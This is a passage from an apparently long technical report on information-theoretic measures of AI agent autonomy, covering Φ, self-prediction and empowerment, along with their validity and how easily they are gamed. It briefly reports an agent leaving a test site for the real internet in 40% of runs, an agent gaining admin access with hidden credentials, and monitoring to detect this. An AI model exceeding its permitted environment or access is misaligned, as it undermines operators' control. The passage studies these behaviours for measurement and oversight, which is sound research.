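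Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun (2020) gave an early response to the unfolding argument in *A reply to "the unfolding argument"*. According to a blog summary, SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), they accuse the argument's proponents of reasoning within a behaviourist and functionalist framework, and regard what is known about a person's internal structure as fair evidence. Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023), in *When philosophical nuance matters*, also reject some of the argument's assumptions and the methodology it prescribes for consciousness research.

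These replies challenge the fourth premise. If internal workings can count as evidence, an experimenter can tell the twins apart by looking inside them. But treating one kind of wiring as evidence of consciousness is hard to justify without already believing the theory.

Other researchers generalised the unfolding argument into a *substitution argument*, which would count against all existing theories of consciousness under certain assumptions about how experimenters infer experiences. This may suggest that the original argument proves too much. *C-Wars* (Ganesh, 2020) defends the original argument against this criticism.

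Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) also answer their critics in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, where they allow that integrated information theory "may be a good theory of something, but not of consciousness". It might, for example, be a good theory of autonomy.

### What changes when the target is autonomy

The argument is much weaker against measures of autonomy. Consciousness is supposed to be a fact about a system however scientists define it, and people's reports are the main evidence for it. Autonomy has no comparable source of evidence, since an agent's report that it is self-governing proves very little. If "autonomous" partly means that a system's own parts determine what it does, then examining those parts is the obvious way to test for autonomy, and it isn't circular. For example, researchers can check empirically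 whether a network has loops.

However, this answer can easily turn the dispute into one about words. Anyone can define autonomy to require loops and then correctly report that the clock has more of it than the loaded row. The definition still needs a justification, and the strength of that justification depends on which sense of autonomy is meant.

Behaviour is enough to measure operational autonomy, provided that it includes responses to operators. Two agents with the same behaviour but different mechanisms respond to the same commands in the same way and act without approval equally often, so replacing one with the other would not change how much control an operator has.

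Assessing constitutive autonomy requires looking at the mechanism, but the unfolding argument hardly affects this kind of autonomy. Unfolding preserves the signals that a network sends, but not the production of its parts. A feed-forward copy of a bacterium's signalling network would send the same signals without building a membrane. If someone attached machinery that built and repaired the whole system, an observer could see this self-production happening, even though it is part of the mechanism.

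Behavioural autonomy is the difficult case, because twins guide their interaction with the surroundings equally well as long as their behaviour matches. The best reason to care about the mechanism here is that it helps predict untested behaviour. An agent with four binary sensors can receive $2^{40}$, or about 1.1 trillion, sequences of readings in ten steps. No examiner can try them all, but one who finds that a rover runs a fixed script knows that it will not steer around a boulder.

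On this view, a structural measure is worth using only if it improves such predictions. The yeast model gives some evidence that Φ does, since the full network has a higher Φ than its backbone and also completes its cycle from more starting states. The clock and the loaded row suggest the opposite, since the clock is the integrated machine but is more fragile. If an investigator flips one of the clock's two cells, both hold the same value and the clock stops permanently. Flipping one cell of the loaded row causes one wrong output, after which the row continues as before.

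Doerig and colleagues would count such interventions as further inputs, as they do electrodes in a brain. A complete twin would then have to respond to these interventions in the same way, so the clock and the row would not qualify. This keeps the argument consistent, but it means many practical "twins" differ in ways an experimenter can detect.

Albantakis's agents would allow a more systematic test. An experimenter could select pairs with the same input–output function but different Φ, disable one hidden unit at a time, and count how many paths each agent still completes. If the agents with higher Φ tended to complete more paths across many pairs, Φ would provide information that can't be obtained by observing undisturbed behaviour. Otherwise, Φ would still describe the agents' wiring, but there would be little reason to treat a difference in Φ as a difference in behavioural autonomy.

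For software, the examiner must also decide which mechanism to examine. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes the algorithm a system runs from the causal structure of the physical components that run it. A program can contain a loop even if the chip's components do not constrain each other in the same pattern. Engineers can also move the program to another chip without changing its behaviour, and the move may change a score for the hardware but not a score for the program.

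## Applying the measures to learning agents and language models

Albantakis could put each of her evolved networks into every possible state, but trained agents are rarely that small. An agent's behaviour may depend on billions of learned numbers, and its state may be a long vector of activations, several pages of text, or both. An analyst has to replace this state with something simpler and then estimate probabilities from samples, and both steps can change the score.

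### Reinforcement-learning agents

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, tracked self-prediction, conditional self-prediction and non-trivial closure while such agents trained. They also split each quantity into shared, unique and synergistic information. (Their $A_0$ conditions on the environment's present state, so it is $A_1$ in the notation used here.)

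In Ingel and colleagues' first task, an agent on a 5 by 5 grid collects food that appears in the corners. It gains 10 points for reaching the food and loses 1 for every move. The food has a 4% or 10% chance of vanishing at each step. They knew all the transition probabilities, so they could calculate the measures exactly. Deciding what counts as the agent's state was harder. Using its location gave results that were difficult to interpret, so they used the set of corners that the agent might be heading for.

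Non-trivial closure rose during training, while both measures of autonomy fell. When the food vanishes 4% of the time, the best strategy is to always chase it, and the information unique to the agent ended at 0, making the trained agent a copier at the level of its destination. Ingel and colleagues suggest that optimal behaviour is more restrictive and so leaves less room for autonomy. When they discuss both tasks together, however, they describe autonomy as rising through most of training and falling at the end, which is hard to reconcile with the results they report for the grid. Using random instead of fixed starting states also changed the measures considerably in the first half of training.

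In the second task, the agent had to reproduce the repeating sequence 2, 1, 1. With probability $h$, the environment showed a blank instead of the current symbol, so the agent needed a memory. Its neural network included a 32-unit LSTM, a layer that carries a memory vector from one step to the next. Ingel and colleagues trained 30 agents at each of 11 values of $h$ between 0 and 1, using deep Q-learning, in which a network learns to estimate the future reward of each action. Every 100 training steps, they froze the agent and recorded 600 steps of activity. They then sorted the memory values into 15 equal bins and estimated the probabilities by counting.

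At $h = 0.9$, one agent improved from about two-thirds of answers correct, which it could have achieved by always answering 1, to a nearly perfect score. The information shared between its memory and the environment rose along with its success. Across all 30 agents, this correlation was stronger at higher values of $h$. By the end of training, $A_1$ made up most of the information about an agent's next state when $h$ was above 0.5, but only a small part when $h$ was lower. Ingel and colleagues conclude that agents are more autonomous when observations are scarce. This conclusion depends on dividing $A_1$ by the total information, because $A_1$ in bits decreased along with the total.

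A stronger test is whether the scores predict how well an agent copes with conditions outside its training. When Ingel and colleagues swapped 20% of the visible symbols for wrong ones, success correlated with the unique information an agent had in the original task, again more strongly at high $h$. They also replaced the sequence with 2, 2, 2. Most agents then acted as copiers when they could see the new symbols and as clocks, continuing the old sequence, when they could not. A score averaged over both conditions does not show this switch. The scores had no interesting relationship with success in this test.

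These results show that the measures can be estimated for a learning agent and carry some information about its strategy. The results are weaker evidence that the measures track autonomy, because the correlations combine recordings from throughout training, and practice improves both success and the use of memory. The data are also sparse. With 15 present states, 15 next states and six environment states, there are 1,350 possible combinations, more than twice the number of recorded steps. Even if many of these never occur, information estimates from sparse counts tend to be too high.

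Ingel and colleagues also suggest that unique information might be a better measure than $A_1$, because $A_1$ includes synergy, but they leave the question open. Measured by unique information, the parity machine's score would drop from 1 bit to 0.

### Sampling noise can look like autonomy

The pattern agents always took the action with the highest estimated value, so they made no random choices. Like any deterministic system with a known starting state, they would have an $A_m$ of 0 with a long enough history. Language models have the same problem, with a further complication. The following derivation is original to this report and extends Albantakis's remark about long histories and noise.

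A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a random draw then picks one. As Li (2025) notes in *Can "Consciousness" Be Observed from Large Language Model (LLM) Internal States?*, the same model produces the same internal states whenever it receives the same input. Apart from small rounding differences between runs, the draws are therefore the only source of randomness. Let $R_t$ be the draws at step $t$ and $E_t$ everything that reaches the agent from outside. The next state is then

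$$S_{t+1} = f(S_t, E_t, R_t).$$

Suppose the analyst knows the starting state and the complete history of inputs, $E_{0:t}$. The only remaining uncertainty about $S_t$ is how the earlier draws came out, and those draws can affect $S_{t+1}$ only through $S_t$. Conditional self-prediction with the full history is therefore

$$I(S_{t+1};S_t|E_{0:t}) = I(S_{t+1};R_{0:t-1}|E_{0:t}).$$

The right-hand side is the information that the agent's next state retains about its earlier random draws. Without random draws, this information is 0, so an agent that carries out a complicated plan for weeks scores the same as a program that prints one word forever.

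When the model draws tokens at random, a user can raise the score by changing the *temperature*. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities of the next token more even, and one below 1 concentrates them on the most probable tokens. At 0 the model always produces the most probable token. Suppose an agent first chooses between two plans, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, and keeps its choice in the context window.

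| Temperature | Probability of the likelier plan | $A_m$ with full history (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.988 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

The agent keeps to its plan equally well in every row, and only the first choice becomes more random. The effect grows with the amount of text. If the context window retains everything the agent writes, the agent is scored like a recording coin with a very long memory, and 1,000 tokens averaging half a bit of randomness each give a score of 500 bits.

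Using a shorter history leaves the noise in the score and adds remembered input to it. Suppose the same agent also receives one of four equally likely deadlines at the start and remembers it. Many steps later, the score depends on whether the analyst treats the deadline as known.

| Inputs the analyst knows | Draws the analyst knows | Score at temperature 1 (bits) | Score at temperature 2 (bits) |
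|---|---|---|---|
| Latest only | None | 2.47 | 2.81 |
| All | None | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| Latest only | All | 2 | 2 |
| All | All | 0 | 0 |

The third row avoids both problems. It treats the random number generator as part of the environment and counts only older input that the agent still carries. An analyst who runs the model can do this by recording the seed, the number from which the computer generates its draws. The result measures memory, so it suits only people who accept memory as part of autonomy.

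Another solution is to treat the agent's identity as uncertain. Suppose the analyst records the agent's current plan as its state and does not know which of four system prompts (a developer's standing instructions) it received. If the four prompts lead to four different plans under the same inputs and draws, the plan carries 2 bits at any temperature, even when the analyst knows every later input and draw. This measures how much an agent's course depends on which agent it is, and seems closer to behavioural autonomy than retained noise does. But the analyst chooses the alternatives, and a longer list of prompts allows a higher score.

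Moving the agent's own writing outside the boundary, as with the notes file, doesn't help, because the record then shows how the draws came out and the score is 0 at every temperature.

### Empowerment from text records

Other researchers have measured what language-model agents can bring about. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, estimate a variant of empowerment from records of what agents observed and did. Instead of taking the maximum over all ways of choosing actions, their *effective empowerment* uses the choices that the agent makes:

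$$\mathcal{E} = \text{average over } s_t \text{ of } I(A_t;S_*|S_t=s_t),$$

where $S_*$ is the state a random number of steps later, with nearer steps more likely.

Simple counting works badly with text because many sentences can describe the same state. The estimation method, EELMA, first converts each observation and action into a list of numbers using a pretrained language model. It then trains two small networks to pick out the later observation that followed each moment from others taken from different runs. The estimate is how much better the true later observation scores when the networks also receive the action.

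Song and colleagues first checked EELMA on text versions of a grid game and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could calculate empowerment directly. They then compared its estimates with task reward on WebArena, a set of simulated websites, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service.

| What they compared EELMA with | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Direct calculation in the two games | 0.80 to 0.94 |
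| Reward in three WebArena domains | 0.83 to 0.94 |
| Reward in WebArena's shopping domain | No clear relationship |
| Reward in all WebArena domains pooled | 0.39 |
| Reward in τ-bench, pooled | 0.71 |

The agreement with direct calculation is good evidence that the method estimates the intended quantity. The agreement also held when Song and colleagues varied the wording of the grid observations. The typical error was then 0.05 bits for EELMA, compared with 0.30 bits for counting.

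The link with reward is less certain. The WebArena comparison covers only four models, and the τ-bench comparison only three sizes of one model. In τ-bench's airline tasks, empowerment and reward both rose with model size, with empowerment going from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74, but three values would fall in a given order by chance one time in six. In the retail tasks, empowerment fell as model size increased, because the smaller models invented invalid tool calls and EELMA counted the resulting variety of error messages as control. On the simulated Reddit site, one model scored high partly because 40% of its runs left the test site for the real internet. It failed the task, but leaving the site is arguably a sign of operational autonomy that a measure of success would miss.

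Song and colleagues also tried EELMA as a monitor. In a modified shopping site, agents needed a username and password from a hidden page to reach the administrator's panel. Entering valid details scored 0.27 bits on average, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. The negative value is an effect of the approximation. Such scores could help an operator notice when an agent gains more access than it needs, without listing every such action beforehand.

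Randomness also distorts effective empowerment. If an agent's situation completely determines its action, the action adds no information about the future, and the score is 0 however much the action achieves. An agent that moves at random on an open grid, by contrast, gets the maximum one-step score of 2.32 bits. The agents in these experiments varied their actions partly because they had many different goals. Comparing two agents therefore requires the same range of goals and the same sampling settings for both.

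### Coordination in groups of agents

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, asks when a group of agents is an integrated whole rather than just a collection. In his experiment, ten agents each propose a whole number, and the sum has to match a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, and they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total swings back and forth, so they need to respond differently.

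Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. One contained only the rules, another also gave each agent a persona, and the last added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. His main score compares the group with its members:

$$I(V_t;V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{10} I(X^k_t;V_{t+1}).$$

Here $V_t$ is the group's error and $X^k_t$ is how far agent $k$'s guess is from an equal share of the target. The score resembles $W$, so duplicated information can make it negative. Riedl therefore also calculated the synergy within each pair of agents and the information that groups of three carry about the next error. He reduced each variable to two values to limit the number of combinations, and compared the results with shuffled data.

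Groups showed synergy under all three prompts, but the evidence comes from testing many groups together. Only about 3.5% of individual groups had a significant main score at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance if there were no effect. The combined test across groups was still highly significant, as was a separate test on the median after correction for bias. The method can therefore compare prompts across hundreds of groups, but an auditor could learn very little from it about a single team of agents.

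The groups of three carried information about the next error only under the last prompt. Even then, a third agent added almost no information beyond the most informative pair, so Riedl attributes the stability to alignment between agents rather than complex three-way coordination. The prompts did not significantly change the overall success rate. Neither synergy nor duplicated information predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both did better.

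*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) presents Riedl's study as a test of whether a group's apparent emergence is real. As measures of autonomy, the scores address integration but not independence, because all ten agents receive the same feedback and none of the scores conditions on it. Conditioning on the feedback would not cleanly solve this, since the feedback depends on the agents' own guesses. Riedl also cautions that synergy does not imply sophisticated cognition, since very simple systems can have it.

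### What "Φ" has meant for language models

Several papers apply integrated information theory to language models, but they calculate quantities other than the interventional Φ. *Superficial Consciousness Hypothesis for Autoregressive Transformers* (2024) takes the information a system's past state provides about its present state and subtracts the same quantity calculated separately for each of two parts. The result is the observed version of $W$ for a chosen split, which was −1 bit for the clock.

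Li applied the third and fourth versions of the theory to a model's hidden states for answers to tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. Hidden states are the vectors of activations that represent each token. Li treated each dimension of these vectors as a node in a "representation network" and the sequence of tokens as the network's history. The analysis found no statistically significant indicators of consciousness. Li describes the network as independent of the model's architecture, so even a positive result would have been about the representation of a text, not the model's causal structure.

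In *Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs*, Akbari, Sameti and colleagues (2026) used a similar approach to create a training reward. They compressed each token's representation to a smaller set of numbers and turned each number into 0 or 1, depending on whether it was above the average. They then counted how often one pattern followed another in the text and calculated Φ from the resulting table. Because Φ took a lot of computation and gave limited results as a reward, they replaced it with *intrinsic information*, which is high when each state has one definite cause and one definite effect. Training on this reward shortened answers by up to 31% on some tasks while keeping accuracy similar, but this is not evidence that the model became more integrated.

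The table of transitions is a particular weakness. A text of 500 tokens contains only 499 transitions. Ten binary units have 1,024 possible states, so at least 525 of them have no observed successor. If a state occurs only once, its successor looks certain even if the real process is random. The table also links each token only to the one before it, although a transformer's representation of a token can depend on all the earlier tokens.

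According to the theory's developers in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025), the transition probabilities must be those that an experimenter would obtain by systematically manipulating and observing the system's physical units. Counting transitions in a text does not involve such manipulation. A single pass through a model's layers has a Φ of 0, so a positive value from a sequence of tokens must describe something other than that pass. Marshall and colleagues also hold that the functions a computer performs do not make it conscious, but that whether its physical causal structure could do so remains to be studied.

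### States, samples and compression

The computation needed for Φ grows exponentially with system size, as *Estimations of Integrated Information Based on Algorithmic Complexity and Dynamic Querying* (2019) also describes, so the full calculation is infeasible for any current language model. The table compares a system of 20 binary units with the hidden state of one token at one layer. Li gives 4,096 as a typical size for such a state, and the comparison treats each of its numbers as a single bit, which understates the computation required.

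| Quantity | 20 binary units | 4,096 binary units |
|---|---|---|
| Possible states | About 1 million | About $10^{1233}$ |
| One-way cuts of the whole system | About 1 million | About $10^{1233}$ |
| One-way cuts of every possible subset | About 3.5 billion | About $10^{1954}$ |

At 1,000 interventions per second, an investigator could put the 20 units into every possible state once in about 17 minutes. No increase in computing power will make the second column feasible, and that column covers only a tiny part of a model. A model with 32 layers processing 1,000 tokens has about 131 million activation values.

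Observational measures avoid the cuts but still need data. If an analyst records 1,000 transitions between large states and no state occurs twice, each state appears to predict its successor perfectly, and simple counting puts self-prediction at $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits. Pure noise would produce the same estimate, though its true value is 0.

Better estimators reduce this error, but McAllester and Stratos (2018) proved in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that no method can guarantee a high value from a realistic number of samples. Suppose a method returns a number that, with 99% confidence, does not exceed the true mutual information, whatever the distribution. Given $N$ independent samples, that number is at most

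$$2\ln N + 5$$

with a probability of at least 96%. The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. A million samples can therefore guarantee no more than about 47 bits. To guarantee the 500 bits of retained randomness in the earlier example, an analyst would need more than $10^{74}$ samples. Successive steps of one run are not independent, so a long log counts for fewer samples than it has steps.

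The theorem limits guarantees, but an estimate can be accurate without one. McAllester and Stratos recommend estimating two entropies separately and subtracting one from the other, though the result can be too high or too low. A language model outputs a probability for each token it produces, so an analyst can estimate the randomness in sampled text by averaging the negative logarithms of these probabilities over many runs. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the analyst knows the distribution. The values that Song and colleagues report are far below the theorem's limit, so their estimates face other problems, such as imperfect training of the networks.

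Compressing the states makes estimation easier but can distort the result in either direction. Compressing only the agent's state can lower self-prediction or leave it unchanged. For example, the clock scores 0 if the analyst records only whether its two cells match, since they always differ. Compressing the environment, however, can raise conditional self-prediction. The copier with alternating input has an $A_1$ of 0, but it scores 1 bit if the environment is recorded too coarsely to show the input. A language-model agent could likewise get credit for a response that depended on one word in an email if the analyst's summary of the email left that word out.

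### Access to the agent

Many developers keep their models' weights private and return only text, sometimes with token probabilities. An outside analyst can edit the prompt and rerun the model but can't set its activations, which rules out interventions on the internal mechanism. Published weights make these interventions possible on the program, but they don't give access to the causal structure of the hardware, which Marshall and colleagues regard as the relevant system for Φ.

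In the table, "logs" means records of ordinary use. "Repeated runs" means that the analyst can also control what the agent receives or does.

| Measure | Access needed | Requirements for a language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy-based and statistical complexity | Logs | A long sequence of outputs |
| Share of control exerted by operators, β | Logs | Every command, approval and decision |
| $A^*$, $A_m$ and $J$, with text as the state | Logs | The context, notes and inputs at every step |
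| Effective empowerment | Logs | Observations and actions from many runs with varied goals |
| Synergy within a group | Logs | Each agent's actions in many independent groups |
| $A_m$ with known draws | Repeated runs | Control over the random seed |
| Programmability | Repeated runs | Control over the inputs |
| Empowerment as first defined | Repeated runs | A test environment in which the analyst chooses the actions |
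| Value of information for survival | Repeated runs | A way to scramble the agent's knowledge and a definition of survival |
| $A^*$ and $A_m$, with activations as the state | Internal access | Permission to read activations |
| Effective information and causes of an action | Internal access | Permission to set activations as well as read them |
| Φ | Internal access | Control over the physical units, and a very small system |

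## Whether any score can serve as a test

The table gives the values of the main measures for the five machines. The input is a series of fair coin tosses unless a row names another, and information is in bits. In rows marked "low", a low value is meant to indicate autonomy.

| Measure | Copier | Clock | Recording coin | Parity machine | Delay line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity $4E(1-E)$, overlapping pairs | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
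| Autopoiesis ratio, overlapping pairs, input 1 nine times in ten | 1 | 1.004 | 0 | 0.78 | 1 |
| Statistical complexity of the output | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Programmability, 0s against coin tosses | about 1 | 0 | about 0 | about 1 | about 1 |
| $A^*$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $A_1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $A_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $J$ (low) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Effective information | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
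| Φ | 0 | above 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Degree of autonomy α | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Operator's control, state hidden (low) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Empowerment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value of information for survival | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Six-point test | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |

No measure gives all five machines different values. The autopoiesis ratio comes closest, with four, but it scores the copier almost as high as the top machine, even though the copier is the closest to an agreed case of no autonomy. Only $A_1$ places the copier alone at the bottom, and it gives the other four machines the same value. Self-prediction, information flow and both measures of operator control give the clock and the recording coin the same value, so none of them separates a fixed routine from noise.

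Effective information and $A_2$ together distinguish the machines better than either does alone. The copier scores (0, 0), the parity machine (0, 1), the delay line (1, 0), the recording coin (1, 1) and the clock (2, 1), so each machine has its own pair. The pairs still don't rank the parity machine against the delay line, since each scores higher on one measure.

The last three rows may well be right, because none of these machines acts on its input, depends on knowledge to survive or builds its own parts. But five zeros are little evidence of whether a measure would respond to the property in a machine that had it.

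The clock also shows what can go wrong when the same machine is described in an equivalent way. Replace its two cells with two other bits: $P$, which is 1 if the cells differ, and $Q$, the value of the first cell. Anyone who knows $P$ and $Q$ can work out both cells. The rules become

$$P_{t+1} = P_t, \qquad Q_{t+1} = P_t \text{ XOR } Q_t.$$

$P$ now affects $Q$, but $Q$ never affects $P$, so Φ drops to 0. The whole-minus-parts score $W$ under uniform interventions falls from 2 bits to 1. Self-prediction and effective information stay the same because they treat the whole state as one variable. A supporter of Φ can reply that the cells are the physical parts, while $P$ is only a fact about them. That is a good reply for a circuit, but it gives no guidance for a program, which could store $P$ and $Q$ as easily as the values of the two cells.

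### No agreed cases to check against

Calling the copier's score a mistake assumes that the copier has no autonomy. A test needs many cases this clear, and there are few others. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) makes this point about customer-service agents, which researchers score with automatic rules, language-model judges and checks of the agent's log. Finding out whether these methods are interchangeable requires a human standard that is independent of all of them and rates each attribute separately. People can at least agree on whether an agent should have issued a refund, but nobody has assembled a comparable set of artefacts agreed to be autonomous or non-autonomous.

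Researchers have checked their measures against intuitions about simple models, as Seth did with G-autonomy. *Autonomy in Music-Generating Systems* (Bown and Martin, 2012) gives a reason to distrust such intuitions. People take the autonomy of other humans for granted, so they have little practice at detecting it in anything unfamiliar.

A tape player ignores anyone who plays along with it, and its own past predicts its output perfectly once an observer has heard the tape often enough. The usual formulas therefore give it a high autonomy score, which seems absurd. One repair is to deny autonomy to anything completely predictable, but a tape could hold so much varied music that no observer would ever learn to predict it. The other is to record different variables, such as which tape is in the machine, whether it is playing and how loud it is. A person sets all of these, so the tape player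 now scores low.

The second repair gives the right answer, but only because the analyst already knew it. If analysts choose variables until the score agrees with intuition, that agreement is not evidence for the measure.

The psychometrician Denny Borsboom, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, considers a test valid if the attribute it measures exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the result. An experimenter could therefore check an autonomy score by changing an agent's autonomy and seeing whether the score changes. This is easy for operational autonomy, because a developer can add or remove an approval step without changing anything else. For behavioural autonomy, researchers would first have to agree on which change to the agent counts as a change in autonomy.

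### The comparison with early thermometers

Defenders of these measures can point out that temperature once had no reference standard either. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on a book by the philosopher Hasok Chang, gives readings from thermometers filled with different liquids. The thermometers all agreed at 0 and 100 degrees because their makers had set those points.

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
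|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Nobody could look up the true temperature to decide which liquid gave the right reading. Theory could not settle the question directly, because testing a theory of heat required a thermometer. Chang argues that the concept and the instruments improved together, in a process he calls *epistemic iteration*. People began by ordering things from hot to cold, early instruments made the ordering more precise, better theories followed, and these led to better instruments. This circularity was harmless because an experimenter could check a mercury thermometer against a gas thermometer that worked on a different principle.

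Autonomy measures could improve in the same way, but only if several conditions are met first. Thermometers using the three liquids gave different distances between temperatures but put the temperatures in the table in the same order. (Water fails to preserve the order just above freezing, where it contracts as it warms.) Autonomy measures give different orders, since $A^*$ ranks the delay line above the parity machine and $A_2$ ranks it below. Thermometer makers also had two fixed points that anyone could reproduce. The copier might serve as a lower fixed point for behavioural autonomy, but no machine is an obvious upper one.

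Temperature also appears in laws that relate it to pressure, volume and other quantities, so a bad scale soon causes problems in those laws. An autonomy score would need similar connections, for instance to how an agent behaves when its surroundings change. Without them, researchers would have no reason to prefer one scale over another.

Most basically, a test needs a single property to measure. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* objects to a similar comparison between temperature and quality of life because researchers can standardise the meaning of the first but not of the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article describes other concepts of this kind, including poverty and race, which have too many aspects to fit on one scale without losing some of their meaning. Autonomy in general seems to be one of them, but operational autonomy and constitutive autonomy, each taken separately,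 may not be.

Consciousness researchers have had the same argument. Michel, in *Calibration in Consciousness Science*, rejects the sceptical claim that nobody can calibrate procedures for detecting consciousness. *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science* (2025) proposes looking repeatedly for regularities in nature and using each one to refine the search. For autonomy, this means checking whether its supposed marks occur together. If agents that hold to a plan also tend to recover from damage and adapt to new places, researchers could refine a score to measure whatever these abilities have in common. The evidence so far is discouraging, because the share of actions caused from within was unrelated to the other measures among Albantakis's agents. However, that result comes from one task and 97 very small networks.

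### Skill under another name

In their 2026 compendium of agent criteria, Lassiter and Bent state that most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. They give no count, so this is an informed impression. Their one example is the five-level scale by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, on which an agent reaches the middle level when it can do most tasks independently. An agent must be good at tasks to do them independently, so a stronger model may score higher even if its operators have changed nothing.

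Such a score could look valid for a long time, because it would rise with each new model, as people expect, and correlate with other autonomy scores that had the same fault. But a regulator who relied on it might impose extra supervision on a capable agent that asks permission for everything and overlook a less capable one that acts without asking.

Feng and colleagues propose measuring how much user involvement an agent requests to complete a task. The user can be a person or another AI agent, and the evaluator works out the level of autonomy from the log. This measure is much closer to operational autonomy, but the agent's skill can still affect the result. Suppose two shopping agents each contact the user ten times, one because its instructions require approval for each purchase and the other because it can't work the checkout page. The evaluator has to count requests for permission separately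 from requests for help.

Another problem is that the method classifies an agent by the involvement it needed when it succeeded, so an agent that never asks anything and succeeds one time in ten would reach the highest level. Comparing only agents with similar success rates avoids this but leaves out many agents.

Some benchmarks do not even measure skill reliably. *Measurement Without Validity* cites a study that found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular agent benchmarks. In one case, agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline-booking tasks. The paper also cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions, none of which covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Using a capability benchmark to measure autonomy may therefore miss the behaviour that worries regulators most.

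### Where to put the pass mark

Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius, but nobody has found a comparable change in an agent when its $A_1$ reaches 1 bit or its α reaches 0.8. A graded score therefore has no built-in pass mark, and whoever uses it has to choose one for their purpose.

Suppose a regulator wants extra supervision for self-directed agents, and failing to supervise one does nine times as much harm as supervising an ordinary tool unnecessarily. Extra supervision is then worthwhile for any agent with more than a 10% chance of being self-directed. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the cut-off is 50%. To apply either cut-off, the regulator must convert an agent's score into a probability, which requires a sample of agents already known to be self-directed or not. No such reference standard exists, so the regulator cannot work out what the pass mark should be.

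*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) builds the pass marks into the scale. A rater gives an AI system a level from 0 to 5 on each of seven dimensions, such as social agency and goal formation, once for periods of use and once for idle periods. To get a 4 for idle periods, the system must pass the *Idle-Gap Test*, in which the rater removes every prompt, schedule and outside event and checks whether the system still does something that comes from its internal state.

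Of six systems, only a companion program called Airi passed. Its average idle-period level was 3.86, and the next highest was 1.86. Presgraves, who developed Airi, was the only rater and raised one of its levels because of recently added features. He based Airi's ratings on eleven months of direct use, but relied mostly on documentation for the other five systems. Presgraves discloses all of this and calls the scores provisional.

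A bigger difficulty is that Airi partly runs on a timer. Presgraves doesn't count a timer as a schedule if it only allots computing time and the content of the activity comes from internal state and can't be predicted from the timer's rule. A rater who rejects this distinction would give the affected dimensions at most a 2. If all six of Airi's idle-period 4s dropped to 2, its average would fall to 2.14, not far above the runner-up's. On a literal reading, the recording coin passes the Idle-Gap Test because it keeps generating unpredictable output internally when nothing prompts it.

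A pass mark also presupposes fixed test conditions. Bown and Martin use a driverless car to show how much those conditions matter. From one second to the next, the "driver" is on the phone, and the car's own state predicts its speed better than the driver's behavior does. Over an afternoon, the destinations the driver enters predict the car's location almost perfectly. The same car could therefore pass a test of autonomy measured over seconds and fail one measured over an afternoon.

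Examiners could agree on a standard environment, just as the boiling point of water refers to a standard pressure. The result would then be reproducible, but it might not hold in other environments. Even small changes to an agent's surroundings can affect its performance. *Measurement Without Validity* cites an experiment in which agents' success rates differed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. If an autonomy score varied as much, an agent near the pass mark could pass with one simulated customer and fail with another.

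### When developers aim for the score

Developers have a reason to change any score that brings them a reward or a penalty. Bown and Martin warn that a high autonomy score may be trivial to get. A programmer can call some of a program's data structures "goals", or divide the program into parts until one part scores well with respect to another. For language-model agents, raising the sampling temperature increases $A_m$ if the analyst doesn't record the random draws.

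Developers who want to avoid regulation would aim for a low score, which is just as easy to get. Suppose an agent makes 10 bits of decisions in an hour and people send it 2 bits of instructions, so that β, the dynamic degree of autonomy, is 0.8. The developer then has the agent ask people eight yes-or-no questions about the colour of a progress bar. People now send 10 bits and β is 0, although the agent still decides everything important.

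Training can exploit a score without anyone intending it, and the shorter answers that Akbari and colleagues' reward produced may be an example.

Optimising for a high score can also make a system too autonomous. Bown and Martin don't think developers should maximise autonomy even in music software, because an improviser that no partner could influence would be a poor improviser. An office assistant that nobody could redirect would also be a poor assistant. For most products the best score is somewhere in the middle and depends on the job.

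Before adopting a score, an examiner could ask a programmer to raise it and then to lower it without changing what the agent does. If the programmer can do either in an afternoon, the score should not decide anything important. The examiner could also keep one measure out of training and compare it with the published ones. A widening gap would suggest that developers were optimizing for the published scores rather than the property they are meant to measure.

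### A portrait instead of a number

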